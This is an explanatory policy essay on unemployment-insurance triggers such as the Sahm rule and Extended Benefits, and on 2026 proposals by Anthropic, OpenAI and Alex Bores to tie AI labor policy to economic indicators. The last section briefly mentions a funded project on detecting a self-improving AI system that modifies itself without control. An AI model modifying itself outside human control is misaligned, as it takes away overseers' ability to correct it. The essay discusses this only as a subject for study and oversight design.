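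Even the total-rate trigger is slow. It uses a three-month average, and national unemployment did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession.

The comparison with earlier years can also end the benefits too soon. If a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there, the state qualifies for two years. In the third year, the rate would have to reach 9.9% to be 110% of an earlier year's rate, so the extra weeks stop even though unemployment has not fallen. This would be a serious defect if AI displaced people permanently, because unemployment might then rise and stay high.

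### What Congress does instead

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, count five emergency extensions in 40 years, which added between 6 and 53 weeks of benefits. The 1991 and 2002 extensions began after the recessions had ended.

Congress has also kept changing the terms. It amended the 1991 program five times and spent $27.9 billion on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Programs to Extend Unemployment Compensation*. The Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* lists 11 further laws for the 2008 program. At that program's peak, people in the worst-hit states could claim benefits for a total of 99 weeks.

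### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a faster trigger in 2019, originally to start stimulus payments early in a recession. The *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which the St. Louis Fed publishes every month, uses only the national unemployment rate:

average = mean of the unemployment rate in the latest three months

indicator = average − lowest such average in the previous 12 months

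The rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.50 percentage points. *One of the most accurate recession indicators* (Ma, 2024) reports unemployment of 4.0% in May 2024 and 4.1% in June. The rate then rose to 4.3% in July, which brought the three-month average to 4.13%. The lowest such average of the previous 12 months was 3.60%, so the indicator was 0.53 and the rule signaled a recession. If July's rate had been 4.1%, the indicator would have been 0.47. Roughly 100 different answers in the household survey could have lowered the rate by that much.

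No recession followed. Until then the rule had a good record, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) summarizes. The rule had fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also fired twice shortly before a recession began, and once, in November 1976, with no recession near.

Fortune (2024) reported that Sahm had warned just before the 2024 signal that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were inflating the reading. New arrivals who are looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job. But the Congressional Research Service found that people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the rise in unemployment over the previous year, and people entering or re-entering the workforce for about one-third. In *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession*, Sahm later noted that revised payroll figures would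 show more weakness in mid-2024 than the first estimates had. No recession followed the signal, but the job market was weakening.

### What the simulation of automatic triggers found

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, economists at Harvard, the University of Chicago and MIT, tested how such triggers would have performed in the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009. They simulated week-by-week work histories for people in every state, matched to official data on how often people move into and out of jobs. They then applied 18 possible benefit rules to the years 2001 to 2015. The rules differed in three respects:

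- whether a Sahm signal added 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefits
- whether a state's unemployment rate could add weeks at one, three or four levels
- whether people kept any remaining weeks after the trigger switched off

For each rule, the model calculates how many of the long-term unemployed the rule would have covered and how weak the labor market was when people received the extra weeks of benefits. It omits any effect of the benefits on how hard people look for work.

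They used the national Sahm rule because applying the rule to each state separately gave many false alarms. After a national signal, state unemployment never fell, and in about half of cases it rose by at least another percentage point. After a state signal, it often stayed level or fell, partly because early state figures are unreliable. An AI trigger for a single region or occupation would face the same difficulty with small samples.

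They first conclude that triggers designed to fire at the start of a recession extend benefits in healthier labor markets than past extensions did. Adding a Sahm trigger did not improve any design's targeting. This is partly built into the test, since a rule that acts early has to act while unemployment is still low. Someone who runs out of benefits in the first month of a recession might still prefer an early trigger, despite its worse targeting.

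The second conclusion is less favorable to automatic rules. Congress's improvised extensions provided about as many extra weeks of benefits as common proposals for automatic triggers would have. Those weeks were also more concentrated in weak labor markets, so even when Congress acted late, the help often came when people needed it most.

Third, automatic triggers about as generous as past practice would have cost almost nothing extra, because Congress ended up paying for similar extensions anyway. AEI, a center-right think tank, objects to a plan from Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet because it would have paid out far more than Congress did in the Great Recession and the pandemic. A cheaper automatic rule would avoid that objection.

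Chodorow-Reich and colleagues don't conclude that governments should rely on improvisation. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension dropped at once from 67 weeks to zero. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber says this uncertainty hurts people, who can't plan around benefits that Congress might not renew. A good record in two recessions also doesn't guarantee that the next Congress will act, particularly if its members disagree about whether AI is displacing anyone.

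### The case for better automatic rules

Three years earlier, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese had proposed repairing Extended Benefits. They would have the federal government pay the full cost, so that states had no reason to refuse the better triggers. They would also drop the comparison with earlier years and add weeks of benefits at 9% and 10% unemployment, for a maximum of 73. Finally, they would make regular benefits easier to get and raise everyone's weekly payment by $50 while their state's trigger was on.

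The $50 increase in weekly benefits may matter most for an early warning. Extra weeks of benefits don't help anyone until their first 26 weeks run out, so adding them in the first month of a recession helps few people at first. A higher weekly payment reaches everyone on benefits immediately. In Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese's simulation of a severe recession, removing the comparison with earlier years adds $7.7 billion a year in benefits, while the $50 increase adds $17.6 billion. In a mild recession, removing the comparison adds nothing. They acknowledge that even the whole package might have only a modest effect on the economy, and defend it mainly as better insurance for people who lose their jobs.

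### How many alarms are real

Suppose a serious shock to employment begins in 1% of quarters, or about once every 25 years. A signal catches 90% of these shocks but also fires in 5% of calm quarters. In 10,000 quarters there would be 100 shocks and 9,900 calm quarters:

real alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

A government using this signal would get a false alarm about every five years and a real one about every 28.

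Waiting for a second signal with the same error rates raises the share of real alarms. In the last row of this table, the second signal also fires in half of the first one's false alarms:

| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Shocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Two signals, unrelated errors | 81 | 25 | 77% | 19 |
| Two signals, shared errors | 81 | 248 | 25% | 19 |

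Both two-signal rules miss nearly twice as many shocks as the single-signal rule. They also delay help, by three months if the second signal arrives a quarter after the first.

Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and job vacancies and found 1,028 that detected all 15 US recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. No indicator based on unemployment alone could do so with correctly timed warnings. Michaillat then simulated what an algorithm choosing among such indicators would have reported since 1978, using only the data available before each episode. On average, the algorithm gave its first warning 1.2 months after a recession began but did not signal the recession with certainty until 4.8 months after the start, compared with 6.3 months for the economists who officially date US recessions.

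In July 2024, the algorithm also signaled with certainty a recession that never came. It used both unemployment and vacancies, as did an earlier two-signal rule that made the same mistake. A cooling job market was raising unemployment and reducing vacancies, so the second signal repeated the first one's error. Indicators that Michaillat selected for giving the earliest warnings on past data did worst on later episodes. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found a similar trade-off, with earlier signals much less consistent in their timing.

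If an alarm has a 15% chance of being real, there are about 5.5 false alarms for every real one. Responding to every alarm is then worthwhile if a correct response does at least 5.5 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Longer unemployment benefits may pass this test, because in a healthy labor market few people stay unemployed long enough to claim the extra weeks.

Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis studied cases in which errors in early unemployment figures gave states longer or shorter benefit extensions than correct figures would have. These mistakes had almost no effect on state unemployment. Most of the extensions came when benefits were already long, so the result may not hold for a false alarm in good times. A trigger that halted the use of a technology or imposed a large tax would need a much more reliable signal.

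### Why a recession rule could miss AI

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity. If AI did people's work more cheaply, output could keep growing while employment fell, and there might never be a recession to detect.

The unemployment rate also depends on what people do after losing work. In October 2026 the US labor force was 170.7 million, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed. Suppose AI displaced another 1.7 million within a year. Unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 5.1% if they all looked for new jobs, which would trigger the Sahm rule, but only to about 4.2% if they all gave up looking. Another 6.0 million people wanted a job in October but did not count as unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

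November's fall in unemployment to 4.0% shows how differently people can interpret a shrinking labor force. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reports that one economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", and notes that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Immigration is an obvious explanation besides AI. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker put net immigration near zero, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) had reported the Sahm indicator at zero in late November.

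Slow displacement might not trigger the Sahm rule even if everyone kept looking for work. If unemployment rose from 4% to 8% over ten years, at 0.4 percentage points a year, the indicator would never exceed 0.4. In states that had adopted the optional 6.5% trigger for Extended Benefits, that trigger would activate after a little more than six years.

Layoffs may not give a warning either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, while hiring was weak. Sahm told Fortune (2026) she is concerned that policymakers who look only for signs of a recession will ignore people who can't find work. Even a perfectly timed trigger wouldn't help most graduates who never get a first job, because eligibility for unemployment benefits depends on past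 earnings.

Triggers designed for recessions might still start benefits in time to help workers displaced by AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to displace more workers in the next downturn, because routine jobs disappeared mainly during past recessions and did not come back. But the triggers could end the benefits when unemployment fell, even if the old jobs were gone for good.

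Unemployment insurance also doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused a job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives this as a reason to improve it before creating special programs for AI, since early guesses about who will be displaced may be wrong. The argument is persuasive for people who lose a job and need time to find another, but much weaker if there are no other jobs to find or if the people affected never had a job.

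Triggers might work better if they tracked how many people have jobs as well as how many are looking. Under the Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*, extra benefits would end only if the share of prime-age adults with a job had also risen, so they would not stop just because people had given up looking. Prime age usually means 25 to 54, which excludes most retirees but also most of the 22-to-25-year-olds whose employment has fallen in the ADP data.

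## Proposals to tie AI policy to economic indicators

In the spring of 2026, two AI companies and a candidate for Congress proposed tying US policy on AI and work to economic indicators. OpenAI published its proposal on April 6. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced an "AI Dividend" two weeks later, and Anthropic followed in June. None of the proposals is law, and only Anthropic's included numbers.

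### Anthropic's three tiers

In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations by how high unemployment goes:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5%, with a lot of job changing | investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| 2 | about 10% | longer unemployment benefits, aid to workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
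| 3 | above historical peaks | lasting income support, with new taxes to pay for it, possibly on AI use |

Anthropic chose the ordinary unemployment rate as the plan's indicator because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the plan, adds that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the clearest single sign that many people are not sharing in the gains.

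Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. It sets no levels for these and doesn't say what should happen if they get worse while unemployment stays low. It proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread and flag early signals, which might fill that gap. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to report on how customers use their systems and how that use affects workers.

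In the second tier, longer benefits would start automatically and on the same terms in every state, unlike today's Extended Benefits. The payments to people who can't find a first job would reach graduates who don't qualify for unemployment insurance.

The government would withdraw support as the labor market recovered from a temporary shock, but support would become more permanent if demand for human work stayed low. Anthropic doesn't explain how officials could tell the two situations apart while unemployment was at 10%. Yet it warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more tightly to having a job.

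The top tier is also vague. The highest monthly unemployment rate since the current series began in 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, but economists estimate that the rate reached about 25% in 1933. In today's labor force, the difference between those two rates is about 17 million people.

Anthropic would support government rules and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement" from the second tier on, which begins at 10% unemployment. This is a surprising position for a company that sells AI, though it insists that the rules apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic doesn't describe the rules, and they wouldn't start automatically at 10% because Congress would still have to write them.

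### OpenAI's adaptive safety nets

*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes that the government first get existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, working properly at scale. The government would then define extra support that expands when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds".

The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists the extra support as more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers. According to Cabili's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (2026), Congress would not have to pass a law each time, and the support would wind down as labor market indicators recovered.

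OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) doesn't specify the indicators, the thresholds or who would set them. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which is fair for a discussion paper, but the missing details determine whether anyone gets paid. Disruption from AI is also much harder to measure than unemployment. If the government had used the monthly count of layoffs that employers blame on AI, with a threshold of 10,000, the safety net would have been off in October 2026 and on in November.

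OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) later announced $1 million for 14 outside projects to work on the details. The projects will report in 2027. A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will connect indicators of disruption to prepared sets of policies. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that starts when an occupation changes broadly.

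### Bores's AI Dividend

Bores was running for the House of Representatives when he proposed direct payments to Americans. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three conditions, any one of which would start them:

- a sustained fall in labor force participation
- squeezed wages in the affected sectors
- rapid productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs

The money would also go to retraining and to the government's capacity to oversee AI. Bores wants "real-world conditions, not political discretion" to start the program. He gives no threshold for any of the conditions, and doesn't say how long a fall must last, which agency would decide, how much people would get or when the payments would stop. Under his policy memo, quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), payments begin when AI "meaningfully displaces American workers", which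 is no more exact.

Bores is more specific about funding. One source is a tax on tokens. Another is warrants, which would give the government the right to buy shares in leading AI companies at a fixed price far above today's. If shares trade at $100 today and the warrant price is $300, the government would profit only if shares rose above $300. At $500, it would gain $200 a share. Bores reasons that the companies would become so valuable only by replacing much human labor, which is when people would most need the money. He would also reduce tax write-offs for AI investments that lead to less work for people.

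The warrants could fail in the case they are meant for. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would keep their prices and profits low while employers went on cutting jobs, and the gains would go to the AI companies' customers. The token tax would still raise money in that case, but it would raise less from a more efficient model doing the same work.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026), so the plan has lost its most likely route into Congress.

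### One invented economy, three answers

Suppose that within a year unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, labor force participation falls from 62% to 60%, the labor share falls from 53% to 50%, and output grows 5% after inflation. For every 1,000 adults, the result is:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the labor force | 620 | 600 | −20 |
| Unemployed | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Employed | 595 | 570 | −25 |
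| Output | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Total pay | 53 | 52.5 | −1% |
| Output per worker | | | +10% |
| Average pay per worker | | | +3% |

About 4% of jobs have disappeared, which would be nearly 7 million in the United States. Most of the people who lost them no longer count as unemployed, and workers who still have jobs earn more on average.

Under Anthropic's plan, this economy is in the first tier. That tier doesn't trigger longer benefits or consideration of the pace of displacement, even though participation and the labor share have both dropped sharply. Even if the 20 people who left the labor force had kept looking for work, unemployment would be about 8%, still below the second tier. If participation fell to 50% and unemployment stayed at 5%, a fifth of the original jobs would be gone, but the economy would still be in the first tier.

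It is unclear whether the OpenAI safety net would activate in this case, because that depends on which indicator it uses. Unemployment might not be high enough to trigger it, but a measure of jobs lost to AI might be, if someone could calculate it.

Bores's payments would probably start. Output per worker has risen almost 10% while employment has fallen, and participation has dropped far enough to qualify if one year counts as "sustained". His wage condition is harder to judge, because average pay has risen 3% but could still be falling in jobs exposed to AI.

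However, Bores's conditions could easily be met without AI. US labor force participation fell by more than three percentage points between 2007 and 2015, largely because of aging and a deep recession. In 2002, productivity grew strongly while employment fell. Bores specifies productivity growth from AI, which would exclude 2002, but an agency would still have to use its discretion to decide how much of the growth came from AI.

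So Anthropic's main trigger would miss serious damage, and Bores's could fire too often. Anthropic could fix much of the problem with its trigger by adding a threshold for the share of adults with jobs, which falls from 59.5% to 57% in this example. The change would be small, because Anthropic already wants governments to watch labor force participation.

### Late readings and who controls them

Unemployment is also likely to rise late even when people keep looking for work. OpenAI found that since early 2024 unemployment had risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk from AI, and cautioned that the effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level openings or wages. The payroll records and job advertisements also support this. Anthropic's choice of an unemployment trigger is still defensible for benefits, because a trigger that only starts payments to the unemployed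 doesn't have to predict anything.

Another criticism is that whoever controls the measurements could keep the safety net from ever starting. Mitchell raises it in *Policy Analysis*, a hostile reading of the OpenAI paper. The unemployment rate is fairly safe from manipulation by AI companies because they don't supply it. A measure of displacement by AI would be less safe, because it would probably depend on usage records that those companies hold, and under Bores's plan they would also be paying the tax. Governments have an interest too, since a higher threshold saves them money.

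Mitchell would replace the trigger with a permanent floor of income, healthcare and housing for everyone. That removes any reason to manipulate the indicator, but paying every US adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, nearly as much as the government collects in taxes withheld from pay. A triggered payment of the same size would save money only in the years when it was off.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's paper as marketing by a company about to sell shares. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, likes the paper's proposals for deregulation but rejects those for redistribution as old ideas that have already failed. OpenAI's motives are a good reason not to let it choose the thresholds, but they have little bearing on whether automatic benefits work.

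### Help for AI's victims or for anyone out of work

The OpenAI paper proposes temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, which then investigated whether imports or a move abroad had contributed to the layoffs. Many workers in the same difficulty never qualified.

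An AI version would have to distinguish between three claims clerks. The first lost a job because the insurer bought an AI agent. The second worked for an insurer that lost its customers to a rival that used AI to charge less. The third worked for an insurer that went bankrupt after a hurricane. All three need much the same help, but only the first could easily prove that AI was the cause.

Will Raderman of Searchlight and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center therefore want Congress to expand the programs that serve all workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise favors reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Anthropic's plan would open longer unemployment benefits to all, but its aid to industries with acute displacement from AI would still face the difficulty of proving that AI was the cause.

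The Progressive Policy Institute's livelihood insurance could be a reasonable compromise. If total employment in claims work fell past a set level, all three clerks might qualify without proving anything about their own employer. The government would need timely employment figures by occupation, though, and US payroll-tax records mostly don't include occupations.

A bill in Congress already ties support for workers to an economic indicator. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23 to prepare for job losses from AI. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), it would cover more kinds of workers and allow 52 weeks of benefits, rather than the usual limit of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5%. The invented economy would not reach that rate, even if everyone who had left the labor force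 were still looking for work.

General unemployment insurance is still designed for people between jobs. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would need other policies as well. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, distinguishes a brief rise in unemployment from a permanent shortage of jobs. In the first case, the aim is to insure people's income while helping them move to new work. In the second, the usual worry that generous benefits discourage work matters less, because there are fewer jobs to take.

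Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that even very high unemployment would not require a new kind of welfare program. Children, retired people and full-time carers already live without wages, and ordinary welfare programs can support them. More productive technology makes such programs easier to afford. This is convincing about what a rich country can do, but it doesn't settle whether the country would keep supporting people without wages once it needed few workers, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

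*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring more workers into contact with unions. The proposal is aimed at workers' bargaining power as well as their income. Unions have a lot of room to grow, as Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) puts membership at just under 6% of private-sector workers and finds that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong.

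### Triggers that slow AI instead of paying people

Brookings distinguishes "buffers", which reduce the harm, from "brakes", which limit automation to gain time. The same indicator reading could trigger either, but a brake needs much better evidence.

If a payment trigger fires by mistake, some people receive money they needed less than the government thought, and the government can stop the payments. If it fires late, the government can make back payments, as Congress did in July 2010 after letting extended benefits lapse. The cause of the job losses hardly matters, since people laid off in a banking crisis need the money as much as people laid off because of AI.

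A policy that restricts AI when unemployment rises needs to identify the cause of the rise. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, and AI caused neither increase. Anthropic clearly has AI in mind when it describes its second tier, but the unemployment rate alone doesn't show whether job losses come from automation or a financial crisis. Restricting firms' use of AI during a financial crisis would do little for the unemployed and might harm firms that were already struggling.

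Anthropic bases its case for slowing down on economic theory. If a technology causes large disruption and governments can compensate people only imperfectly, it may be better to introduce the technology gradually. A rough calculation shows why:

people out of work = people displaced each month × average months to find new work

If AI displaces 200,000 people a month and each takes five months to find another job, about 1 million are out of work at any time. If competition for jobs lengthens the search to 15 months, the number rises to 3 million. Halving the pace of displacement to 100,000 a month then cuts it to 1.5 million, and perhaps further, because fewer people compete for each opening. The same number of people may eventually lose their jobs, but over a longer period.

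The calculation depends on new jobs appearing. If they never do, a brake only postpones the losses. The delay may still be useful, for instance to build up the investment accounts in Anthropic's first tier, but it would not restore full employment.

So no single national figure could justify a brake, but a combination might. There would be a reasonable case for a mild brake, such as longer notice before layoffs, if employment fell mainly in industries that had adopted AI heavily and held up in similar ones that hadn't, displaced people took longer and longer to find work, and many were in hardship even though extra benefits were already being paid. Anthropic's tax credits for keeping staff are milder still and belong to its first tier, though it admits that such subsidies can prop up unproductive firms. A general halt to new uses of AI would do far more damage if mistaken, and economic statistics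 alone seem unlikely ever to be certain enough to support one.

### Whether the reading would come in time

Restrictions on AI become harder to impose the longer regulators wait for better evidence. Suppose an insurer is gradually replacing its 100 claims clerks with AI agents. While it still has 90 clerks, it can give up the agents and hire ten people, but once it has only five, an order to switch the agents off would stop it from paying claims. A regulator could still prevent further job cuts at that point, but could not easily reverse the earlier ones. Switching back would be hardest for the hospitals, banks and government offices that people need most.

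Passing and implementing a law also takes time. The unemployment rate comes out within weeks, but if Congress waited until unemployment reached 10% to start work on Anthropic's pace rules, a regulator might need another year or more to put them into effect. Meanwhile, firms would keep automating, and some might rush to finish before the rules arrived.

Bores thinks people will also lose political power. He argues that demanding a stake in AI companies is far harder once they have captured the wealth. The 1930s give some support to the opposite view, because mass unemployment led to the New Deal, an example OpenAI cites. At 10% unemployment, most workers would still have jobs, and the unemployed could still vote. A government that wanted to enforce limits on domestic firms probably could. But in the 1930s employers and the state expected to need workers again. If AI had removed that need,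 the unemployed would have less bargaining power, and the 1930s would be a poor guide to how they would fare.

Foreign competition is another obstacle. Anthropic argues that a firm can't slow down alone without falling behind. The same argument applies to countries, but Anthropic's plan covers only the United States.

The more worrying case is that people leave the labor force a few at a time and unemployment never reaches 10%. A brake triggered by high unemployment would then never take effect, even as firms lost the staff who knew how to work without AI.

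Passing the powers in advance would save time, but it is hard to get the votes before the harm is visible. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) notes that Republicans would strongly oppose many of the ideas in the OpenAI paper. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for its investment accounts, which can only grow enough to matter if they start before any disruption is visible.

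The same reasoning applies to laws that restrict automation. An early, unreliable signal could trigger an inexpensive measure, such as inspecting whether essential firms still have enough trained people to run for a month without AI. The law would require stronger evidence before limiting further automation. The inspections would waste little money if the alarm was false and would keep the limits enforceable if it was real.

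### Triggers based on who decides

None of these proposals has a trigger based on AI taking over more decisions. Anthropic wants better data on AI use and productivity, but its tiers depend on unemployment. The other triggers depend on displacement, participation, wages or productivity. All of these indicators could stay normal while people lost control of decisions.

The nearest thing to a control trigger is a project that OpenAI is funding at the Institute for Security and Technology. It will define signs that a self-improving AI system is modifying itself without control, and criteria for when companies and governments should respond. The project covers the behavior of AI systems, but not how much authority a bank or ministry has handed over to them. Two of the other funded projects deal with human control in national security and the quality of parliamentary oversight in South Korea,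 but OpenAI's descriptions of them mention no trigger.

Brookings points to state rules that keep a "human in the loop" when firms automate. These rules apply from the first day, but they need an indicator to show whether the human is really deciding, and that indicator could trigger further limits. For example, a regulator could plant wrong recommendations among the loan applications at a sample of banks. If credit officers caught fewer than half of them, the regulator could limit how many cases each officer may approve in a day. The banks could keep their AI agents, and the officers would regain some of the time they need to disagree with the AI. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a better one would have to come from trials that measure how many such errors careful officers catch when they have enough time.
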